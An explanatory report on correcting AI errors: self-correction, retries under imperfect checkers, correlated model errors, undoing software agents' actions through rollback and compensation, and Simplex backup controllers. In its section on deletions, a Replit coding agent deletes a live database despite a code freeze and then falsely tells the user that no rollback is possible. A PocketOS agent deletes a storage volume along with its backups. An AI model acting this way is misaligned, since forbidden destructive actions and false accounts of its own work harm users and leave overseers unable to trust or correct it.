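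A reasoning model may have less to gain from a second pass because it has already checked its work during the first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that when errors were planted in models' written reasoning, the models often corrected them before finishing the answer, including some models with no special training in long reasoning. More checking isn't always better. *More Yap Less Meaning*, a 2026 study of small models, found that longer self-corrections went with lower accuracy, perhaps partly because harder questions lead to longer attempts.

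The best recent evidence for self-correction comes from tasks where checking is much easier than solving. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. A solver can check an answer by substituting the values into the formula. A second pass removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. The second pass turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model on both, went from 97% to 100% on the puzzles but only from 84.0% to 85.1% on the reasoning questions, a gain that could be due to chance.

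A system could instead revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to pick out these answers using signals in the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on fresh data.

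### The limit set by an imperfect checker

Software can also generate answers until a separate checker accepts one. The checker might be a set of tests for a program, or another model that judges the answer. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a share s of the attempts is right. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.2(1 − s)).

If s is 0.6, 60 of every 100 attempts are right and 40 are wrong. The checker accepts 54 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so 87% of accepted answers are right. If s is 0.1, it accepts 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so only 33% of accepted answers are right.

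More retries can't raise that 33%, because each new attempt has the same chance of being right and goes through the same checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the chance of delivering a right answer is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. With s at 0.1, a single attempt gives a right answer 9% of the time, a wrong one 18% of the time, and nothing acceptable 73% of the time. With ten attempts, those figures are 32%, 64% and 4%. Retrying produces more right answers, but it adds twice as many wrong ones, in cases where the system would otherwise have detected that it had no acceptable answer.

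As with recovery blocks, a better checker helps much more. With s at 0.1, a checker that accepted only 2% of wrong answers instead of 20% would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 33% to 83%. Accepting all right answers instead of 90% would raise it only to 36%. Lu and colleagues paired 12 models as solvers and checkers in every combination, allowed up to ten attempts, and confirmed that the limit matters in practice. The gain in accuracy closely followed the gap between the share of accepted answers that were right and the solver's original accuracy.

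Real tasks also vary in difficulty, so answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 10% right, and the checker is the same as before. Of the answers it accepts on the first attempt, 82% are right. Most of the easy tasks finish there, so the retries are mainly on hard ones. Only 60% of the answers accepted on the second attempt are right, and 43% of those accepted on the third. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a 2024 study of code generation, found this pattern with programs and unit tests (short checks of whether a program gives the right result). When the researchers penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the benefit of further attempts soon shrank and then became negative. A system should therefore limit its retries and pass on the tasks that still have no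 accepted answer.

A checker's error rates also depend on the model whose work it checks. Iyengar compared a standard set of programming tests with a more thorough set. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are presumably closer to being right, so the standard tests miss more of the errors. A team that replaces its model should measure its checker's error rates again, even if the tests are the same.

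Stricter filtering isn't always safer either. In another of Iyengar's comparisons, a software agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real programming issues in one attempt. Filtering its fixes with a language model reduced this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use instead. Strict filtering helped only when the agent could make several attempts, each of which has to start from a restored copy of the code.

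### Why attempts share their errors

The arithmetic above treats each attempt at a given task as a fresh draw, but the attempts all come from the same model. Sampling at random can avoid a multiplication error, but it doesn't add a fact missing from the training data or stop the model from misreading an ambiguous question the same way every time.

Llama-3-8B, for instance, solves problems from a set of 128 competition maths questions 27% of the time on average. Iyengar calculates from the model's measured success on each problem that ten attempts would include a right answer 61% of the time. The figure would be 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of them.

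Software can also run the model several times and return the most common answer, which works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. Huang and colleagues found that a vote over nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths from 76.7% to 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model, using the same number of answers, reached only 83.0%. But voting makes the model's most likely answer more likely still, whether or not it is right. On a question with two possible answers, a vote over nine answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 73%, but lowers a 40% chance to 27%.

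Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers from each model to graduate-level science questions. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those sets the agreed answer was wrong. Some questions may have had faulty answer keys, and some of the agreement came from the model's preference for options in certain positions. GPT-4.1 is also an older model without extended reasoning. Even so, a monitor that raised an alarm only when the answers disagreed would have missed many errors. Agreement was more useful for saving computation, since stopping once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

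### When another model or new evidence helps

A second model is useful to the extent that it succeeds where the first fails, which can differ a lot from how good it is overall. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B come from different companies but have trouble with many of the same maths problems. Splitting attempts between them added 1.6 percentage points in Iyengar's data, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent.

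A better model may repeat the original model's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of many models, found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other, as were models with shared characteristics. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of legal knowledge, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

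A different model is more promising as a checker than as another voter. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers and least when they checked their own. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Training for reasoning made models better at checking other families' work but also more likely to accept their own mistakes.

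Adding checkers has mixed results. Iyengar used eight language models as judges and compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. On graduate-level science questions, the extra verdicts raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on how many answers the system had to choose from. On maths problems they made almost no difference, because at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. The only way to know whether extra verdicts will help is to test the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

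*Theorist Toolbox*, a 2026 account of using language models for economic theory, describes a procedure in which a second model tries to find errors in the first one's proofs. It warns that a faulty step that both models accept would go unnoticed. A checker's failure to find an error is some evidence that a proof is sound, but much weaker evidence if the checker tends to make the same error.

New evidence avoids this problem because it comes from outside the models. Running a program shows what it does, and substituting a solution into an equation shows whether it works, regardless of what any model expected. The evidence can still be incomplete. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling, points out that unit tests are less thorough than formal proof checkers and can pass wrong programs or fail correct ones. But the tests' flaws are less likely to coincide with the model's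 mistakes, unless the same model wrote the tests.

Evidence matters most for questions of fact. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with maths and logic than with factual recall, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. If a model gets the date of a court ruling wrong, asking it again, or asking a similar model, may well produce the same date. Retrieving the ruling and putting its text in the prompt has a good chance of correcting the error.

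## Undoing what software agents have done

Running a language model again replaces its first answer, but it doesn't undo what a software agent has already done, such as editing files, changing database records, sending messages or paying bills. Correcting an agent therefore also requires restoring a checkpoint where that is possible and compensating for the effects where it isn't.

### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

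Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions typed into a chat. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not supposed to change anything. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted his production database, the live one the application relied on. Dhaka Stream reported the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

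The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which probably means Lemkin ran it himself. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that no rollback was possible, but this conflicts with Lemkin's posts and seems to repeat the agent's mistake.

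The false answer could have done as much harm as the deletion. A user who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand, or waited until the old backups expired. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or had no information about the recovery options. Its later explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", quoted by Tom's Hardware, is no better as evidence of what happened. After an agent causes damage, the platform's own controls and documentation are the place to look for recovery options.

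Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said the company had backups and offered Lemkin a refund. Over that weekend Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so an agent working on a test copy could not reach the live data. Fortune also lists improvements to the rollback system and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

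According to Replit's current documentation, *Data recovery*, users can restore a development database to a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen moment in the past, up to seven days back on the Core plan.

In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume, roughly the online equivalent of a disk, with a single call. The backups were on the same volume, so the call deleted them too. Lemkin's backups, by contrast, had survived, even though his agent claimed otherwise. Reports differ on what PocketOS recovered, how and when. Any recovery had to use a copy that the call had not reached, or data that the deletion had not yet physically erased.

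### What a rollback needs

A rollback needs a checkpoint from before the mistake, and the checkpoint's age determines how much work the rollback loses. Suppose a company backs up its database at 2 am and an agent deletes half the customer records at 5 pm. Restoring the backup loses 15 hours of changes. Some databases also keep a log of every change, which lets staff rebuild the data as it stood at 4:59 pm. Replit offers this method, called point-in-time restore, for production databases. The log takes up more storage as more data changes.

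The checkpoint must also be stored where the faulty action can't destroy it. A second disk is not enough if the agent's password lets it delete both. The backup needs separate permissions, or the storage service needs to wait some days after accepting a deletion request before erasing the data.

Undoing an agent's actions also requires a record of them. Restoring a file doesn't unsend an email that the agent sent with the file attached, and without a record, nobody may know that the email exists. The agent needs the record too. If it is restored to a point before it sent the email, its history won't include the email, and it may send it again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that addresses this by recording irreversible effects and using the record to restrict what a restored agent may retry.

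The hardest requirement is to preserve legitimate work done after the checkpoint. Replit's rollback, according to a description quoted in The Stack, also removes the user's own later edits, any database changes and the conversation with the agent. Someone who returns to Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday therefore loses Tuesday's good work along with the mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

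- Putting back the saved copy always restored the original text, but it erased anything a colleague had added since.
- Restoring the copy only if nobody had touched the file in the meantime protected the colleague's work but, when there was any, left the agent's mistake in place.
- A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's change. It worked when the agent and the colleague had edited separate paragraphs. When their edits overlapped, it left the decision to a person.

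These were 48 small tests on four sample files. The edits always came one after another, so the tests don't show what happens when somebody is typing during the rollback.

In one database test, an agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its original state but also deleted the user's row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would miss this loss and count the recovery as perfect.

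In the example above, staff who notice the deletion at 8 pm could restore the 4:59 pm data into a second database and copy only the missing customer records back, which keeps the three hours of new orders. This takes more effort than restoring the whole database, and someone has to work out which records the agent deleted and which ones customers had asked the company to remove.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

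Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state must exist in full, in a version history or a saved copy. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

Replit's own restore function can fail the second condition. Restoring a production backup doesn't delete the current data, but a user who restores the wrong backup needs help from Replit's support staff to get that data back. Users must type "restore" before the restoration begins.

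Applied to five common actions, the conditions give roughly this result:

| Action | Class | How to undo it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | Restorable | Put back the saved copy | A colleague has edited the file since |
| Changing a database record | Restorable at first, later only compensable | Write back the old value, or add a correction | Someone has acted on the wrong value |
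| Paying an invoice | Compensable | Obtain a refund or a credit | The supplier refuses or has gone bankrupt |
| Sending an email | Irreversible | Send a correction, which is only a partial remedy | The recipient has already acted on the first message |
| Deleting a storage volume | Irreversible, unless a separate backup exists | Restore the backup | The backup misses recent work |

An action's class depends on the setting and can change with time. If a production database keeps seven days of history, a deletion can be undone for a week and is irreversible after that. The class can also depend on small technical details. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally classed a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, as exactly restorable, but then found that the documented way to undo a commit loses information if the user was in the middle of merging two versions.

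Their full scheme has five classes, from R0, for actions that only read data, to R4, for the actions that are hardest to undo, including anything deliberately sent to outsiders. They applied it to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. They put 333 in R0. Of the other 203, they classed 31 as exactly restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4.

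Those labels are drafts, and they look optimistic. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had classed as exactly restorable, but he put only two tools in that class. The disagreements were about questions such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change and who could reverse it. Because the ratings depend so much on judgement, it makes sense that the classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

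Developers can already attach hints to their tools, for example that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. But no hint marks an action as compensable, so a program that relies on the hints has to treat a refundable payment as either harmless or impossible to remedy. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and the result differed from their draft label for 118 of the tools.

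Software that saves a copy before an action may not need to ask the user for approval. In recorded agent runs, Waghmare and Sufi found 15 additions to files that met their conditions for skipping approval, and a simulated restore recovered all 15 files exactly. However, 14 of the 15 came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. In those runs, the saved copy would have protected the file, but without an approval request the user would have lost a chance to notice the attack.

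### Compensation

Compensation comes from database research. An ordinary database transaction, such as a transfer between two accounts, takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database typically locks the records involved until the transaction finishes, so that nobody can use half-finished results. Locking works well for a transfer that takes milliseconds, but a transaction that runs for hours would delay everyone else who needs the same records.

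In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such long transactions into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. An agent booking a trip might reserve a flight and a hotel and then find that no rental car is available. It would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

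Compensation aims for a result that the people involved can accept, but it doesn't restore the original state. The traveller may owe a cancellation fee, and another customer may have found the flight full in the meantime.

Compensation can also handle later transactions better than a rollback does. Suppose an account holds $100, an agent wrongly pays in $50, and the customer then withdraws $30, leaving $120. Restoring the old balance of $100 would ignore the withdrawal. A compensating payment of $50 out of the account leaves the correct balance, $70. But if the customer had seen the wrong balance and withdrawn $130, the same compensation would leave the account $30 overdrawn. That balance would be correct too, but the customer would have acted on the agent's mistake, and the bank would have to decide who covers the overdraft.

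A compensation can fail like any other action, and some depend on another party's consent. A supplier can take weeks to return a payment. The software therefore has to keep a list of outstanding compensations, retry those it safely can, and pass the rest to a person.

SagaLLM, a system from 2025, applies sagas to plans carried out by several language-model agents. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues tested on scripted insurance cases also uses compensation. An engineer, not the agent, declares in advance whether each action is reversible, compensable or irreversible. The controller is stricter with actions that are harder to undo. Given the same doubt about an agent's reasoning, it monitors a reversible action but refers an irreversible one to a person. In the replay, the controller compensated for the one wrong action that had taken effect, but a single scripted case is not enough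 to judge how well compensation works in practice.

### Returning a coding agent to a checkpoint

Rollback can be precise within an agent's own files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, each time a coding agent calls its language model, saves the files in the agent's workspace and the model's context. The context is the instructions, earlier messages and command results that the model uses as input to generate the agent's next action.

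An agent that gets stuck can ask for a list of checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and the context to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. It reads the results of earlier steps from a log instead of rerunning the commands, so any effects outside the workspace don't happen twice, but it can't undo those effects.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has five to twelve requirements that the agent must satisfy at the same time. After every submission, a checking program reported to the agent the first requirement that the submission had failed. A run ended when the agent succeeded or when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

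The comparison included an agent that simply carried on from its current state, one that started again from scratch with notes on its earlier failures, and one that carried on while a second model reviewed each command and blocked those it judged unsafe. The figures are the average share of tasks completed over three runs:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2% | 33.7% |
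| Start again with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on with a safety reviewer | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind came first with both models, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over starting again could be due to chance. The safety reviewer nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, presumably by blocking commands that the tasks needed.

In one task that shows where the gain comes from, the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a collection of image files. Six of the files had been deliberately damaged for testing, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library correctly but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program replaced the six damaged files with valid ones.

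The agent that carried on recreated the damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. Starting again restored the original files every time but discarded the finished repairs, and after 26 restarts the agent had met only eight. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the cataloguing program. It kept the repairs, recovered the six files, used the right setting and met all ten requirements.

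The gain on MettleBench probably overstates what users should expect, because many of its tasks contain steps that destroy something a later step needs, which is where rollback helps most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks from other researchers, the agent completed 74 with AgentRewind, 70 when it carried on and 63 when it started again. Both benchmarks also supplied a reliable outside check on each submission. An agent working in a company often has no such check, so it may not find out that it needs to go back.

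It is also unclear how much effort the gain took. Zhuang and colleagues measured effort in model and tool calls, of which GPT-5.4 made 50.5 per task on average when it carried on, and they set no limit on the number. Some of AgentRewind's advantage could therefore come from trying for longer, though a separate test makes it unlikely that this explains all of it. The researchers gave each of 50 failed runs two fresh starts from the same point, one with rollback and one without. The agent rescued 15 runs with rollback and four without.

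### Keeping the lesson

Zhuang and colleagues also switched off parts of AgentRewind one at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than the 62.2% the agent achieved without rollback. If the software restores the context but not the files, the agent works from an outdated description of its workspace.

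Without the note, the agent returns to the checkpoint with the same files and context that led to the mistake. Rolling back the context also removes the checking program's message about what was wrong, so only the note makes the second attempt different from the first. The test settings made the model choose its most likely next words every time, so without the note it would tend to make the same choice again. The same tendency limits retries of a single answer.

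Notes can mislead an agent too. Suppose an agent in a simulated laboratory boils some water, makes a mistake, and returns to a checkpoint from before it lit the stove. A note that the stove works is still true, but a note that the water is boiling is now false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to keep notes that are still true after a rollback and drop those that are not. Its memory holds the aim of the task, lasting facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an analysis of why the latest one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the agent reads from the restored checkpoint.

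The agent can ask for a review, but a reviewer running on the same model also checks its progress every four to eight steps, in case the agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the software narrows down where in the history things went wrong, then picks the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which the agent carries out school science experiments. They used 271 tasks and allowed up to 100 steps for each. With DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, the agent completed 67.9% of the tasks without any recovery system. The other versions gave these results, with costs averaged per task:

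| Version | Tasks completed | Steps | Rollbacks | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson only | 70.5% | 36.5 | none | 8.1 |
| Rollback only | 69.4% | 46.7 | 1.30 | 11.8 |
| Rollback and lesson | 76.8% | 42.4 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

Either part alone helped the agent complete only a few more tasks. Together they helped it complete about 24 more out of 271, with fewer steps and fewer extra model calls than rollback alone, probably because the agent repeated fewer of its mistakes. The system still makes nearly ten extra calls per task, which is a lot given that it rolls back less than once per task on average. Most of those calls check whether anything is wrong.

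The benefit depends on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the combination completed 79.7% of the tasks, versus 75.6% with the lesson alone. With the weaker Qwen3-14B, the three versions were within three percentage points of one another. A model that often misjudges why it failed will write poor lessons and choose poor checkpoints.

Rollback can also make an agent worse. Yu and colleagues tested an earlier method, GA-Rollback, which checks the agent's work at regular intervals and goes back when a step looks unreliable. With DeepSeek-V3, it completed 53.5% of the ScienceWorld tasks, 14 percentage points fewer than the agent completed with no recovery system. It rolled back about three times per task. Some of those rollbacks were probably false alarms, which discard good work and use up steps. Adding a second attempt with a written lesson raised its score to 68.3%, about the same as with no recovery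 system.

The combined system lost one of its nine main comparisons. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files, it scored 50.7% with Qwen3.8-27B, while Reflexion, which restarts the whole task with a written lesson, scored 52.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the 24-step limit, which left the agent few steps to use what it had learned after a rollback. Reflexion got a fresh limit for its second attempt. When steps are scarce, a late rollback may leave too few to finish the task.

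Restoration is also easier in ScienceWorld than elsewhere. To return to a checkpoint, the software resets the simulation and repeats the agent's earlier actions up to that point. On a live system, this would resend every email and repeat every payment.

### Three kinds of rollback

Systems that can undo an agent's actions are still rare in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next and found some form of rollback in 27. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

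The figure of 27 is an estimate. A second coder independently labelled 236 of the works. At least one coder marked 19 of these as including rollback, but both marked only 11. The survey also did not try to cover everything published. But even if the true number were three times as high, retrieval would still be far more common.

The count of 27 works also combines three kinds of rollback. Internal-state rollback reverses a change to the agent's own stored information, such as a wrong delivery address. Workflow rollback compensates for the completed steps of an unfinished task, as a saga does. External-effect rollback undoes something outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind the most important and the rarest, and warn that 27 almost certainly overstates the number of works on it. Neither AgentRewind nor Yu and colleagues' system offers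 it, and both groups state that restoring a checkpoint leaves outside effects in place.

The three kinds depend on one another. Suppose an agent stores a false bank account number for a supplier in March and uses it for 12 payments before anyone notices in June. Correcting the number is an easy internal-state rollback. Recovering the money is much harder, and it can't begin until someone knows which payments used the false number. The agent's software has to record this when it makes each payment, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it three months later.

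Researchers currently have little incentive to build agents whose mistakes can be traced and undone. Two widely used agent tests, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent took the right action. According to Ding and colleagues, neither checks whether anyone could trace a wrong action to the stored information that caused it and undo the damage. An agent with no means of recovery can therefore score as well as one that keeps a complete record of its actions.

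## Handing control to a verified backup controller

Rollback can sometimes restore a file that a software agent has damaged, but it can't undo a car crash. Errors in controlling a moving machine have to be corrected while there is still time to avoid an accident.

One established way to hand over control is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The main controller, which may be a neural network that learned by trial and error, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller may do the job slowly or not at all, but engineers have checked in advance that it keeps the system safe. A switch passes along the main controller's commands at first, then hands control to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident.

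A recovery block can test a result after computing it because it can restore the saved variables, but the Simplex switch has to evaluate a command by its predicted effects.

### The safety argument

The switch must hand over control before a failure becomes unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall. The car hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The switch therefore checks that the system is still within the recoverable region, the set of positions, speeds and other conditions from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.

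The safety argument rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. Here the invariant is that the system is in the recoverable region at every check. The proof is short:

1. The system starts in the region.
2. At each check, the switch works out where the main controller's command could take the system by the next check. If every possibility is in the region, and the system stays safe on the way there, the command goes through.
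3. Otherwise the backup takes over. By definition, the backup keeps the system in the region.

Either way, the system is still in the region at the next check, and the same reasoning then applies to the one after that.

The main controller can be a person, a neural network or a buggy program, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof, which doesn't depend on how that controller works. The switch only has to establish whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the main controller's command were wrong. Unlike the expected-cost rule, it doesn't need to estimate how likely the command is to be wrong.

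The proof assumes that the sensors report the true state of the system, that the model predicts its motion correctly, and that the backup works from the current state. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not hold if the real system departs significantly from the model. They also advise against treating a backup as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

The assumption about sensing is probably the weakest for a system that relies on a neural network to recognise objects. A verified braking controller wouldn't have prevented the Uber crash if its switch had used the same wrong predictions of the woman's path. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Simplex layer around vehicles and robots that use large language or vision models. It also proposes that perception software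 report "unknown" when it is too uncertain, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact. The paper is a research agenda and includes no experiment to test how well this would work.

The backup controller also needs a safe state to end in. A car can stop, although a stopped car can also be a hazard, as robotaxis in San Francisco have been. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, but it can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can move into an orbit that avoids other objects.

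### Working out the switching distance

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop.

Handing over at 40 metres would be too late, because the switch checks only every 0.1 seconds and the main controller may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the next check. In that time the car could travel

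20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres

and reach 20.2 metres per second. The backup would then need

20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 metres.

The switch must therefore hand over to the backup controller when the obstacle is less than 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.8 metres away. If it did not hand over at 42 metres, the car could be 39.99 metres from the obstacle at the next check and travelling at 20.2 metres per second. Even with full braking, the car would then hit the obstacle at about 2.9 metres per second.

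Checking every half-second instead would raise the switching distance to about 54 metres, so the backup would take over much earlier. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 2 metres, the switching distance rises by another 2 metres.

An error in the model can be more serious. If the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking from 20 metres per second when it is 42.8 metres from an obstacle will hit it at about 7.6 metres per second. Engineers can allow for wet roads by using 4 in the calculation, which gives a switching distance of 53 metres, but on a dry road the backup would then take over about 10 metres earlier than necessary. Engineers using Simplex therefore still have to trade missed errors against false alarms when they decide how pessimistic to make the model.

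### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighter jets since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an audio warning to pull up sounded in the cockpit and his instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

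Thuloweit writes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that Auto GCAS acts when the aircraft's predicted path touches its profile of the terrain. The system rolls the aircraft upright, then pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system gets its information from GPS and a digital terrain database. A wrong position or a wrong terrain height in the database would therefore undermine the sensing assumption.

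Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that took the controls during a normal low pass would disrupt the flight and could be dangerous in combat. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units, says Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision, so the system waits until the last instant. Acting late avoids false alarms, but it leaves less room for errors in the map, the position or the predicted path. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a test team carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before the system entered service.

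The highest official count of Auto GCAS's successes is on an undated AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, puts the total at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The system also saved an F-22 and its pilot in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

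AFRL adds that three-quarters of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The count of saves can't confirm that percentage because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

More air forces are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan plans to equip its whole F-16V fleet by the end of 2028. Taiwanese lawmakers had pressed for faster installation after an F-16V disappeared in January 2026. The air force thinks a computer failure could have caused that crash, in which case a safety system that relied on the same computer might not have helped.

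Auto GCAS usually corrects a human pilot, not an AI. Its record is good evidence that a simple backup can take over a fast aircraft and save it, but little evidence of how well a backup would work with a learned controller. A badly trained neural network might produce unsafe commands many times in one flight, far more often than pilots pass out.

### Learned controllers in aircraft

In July 2026 the Air Force began tests in which AI agents fly modified F-16s, as part of a programme called VENOM. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft had first flown in June to check that the new equipment worked. The backup is a test pilot who, according to the Air Force, monitors the agent from the cockpit. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026), the US military's research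 agency, calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing, meaning that a person supervises and steps in when necessary.

A test pilot who expects trouble is probably a good backup, and certainly a better one than a bored, distracted operator. But nobody can prove that a pilot will notice every problem and react in time, so the Simplex safety argument doesn't apply to a human backup.

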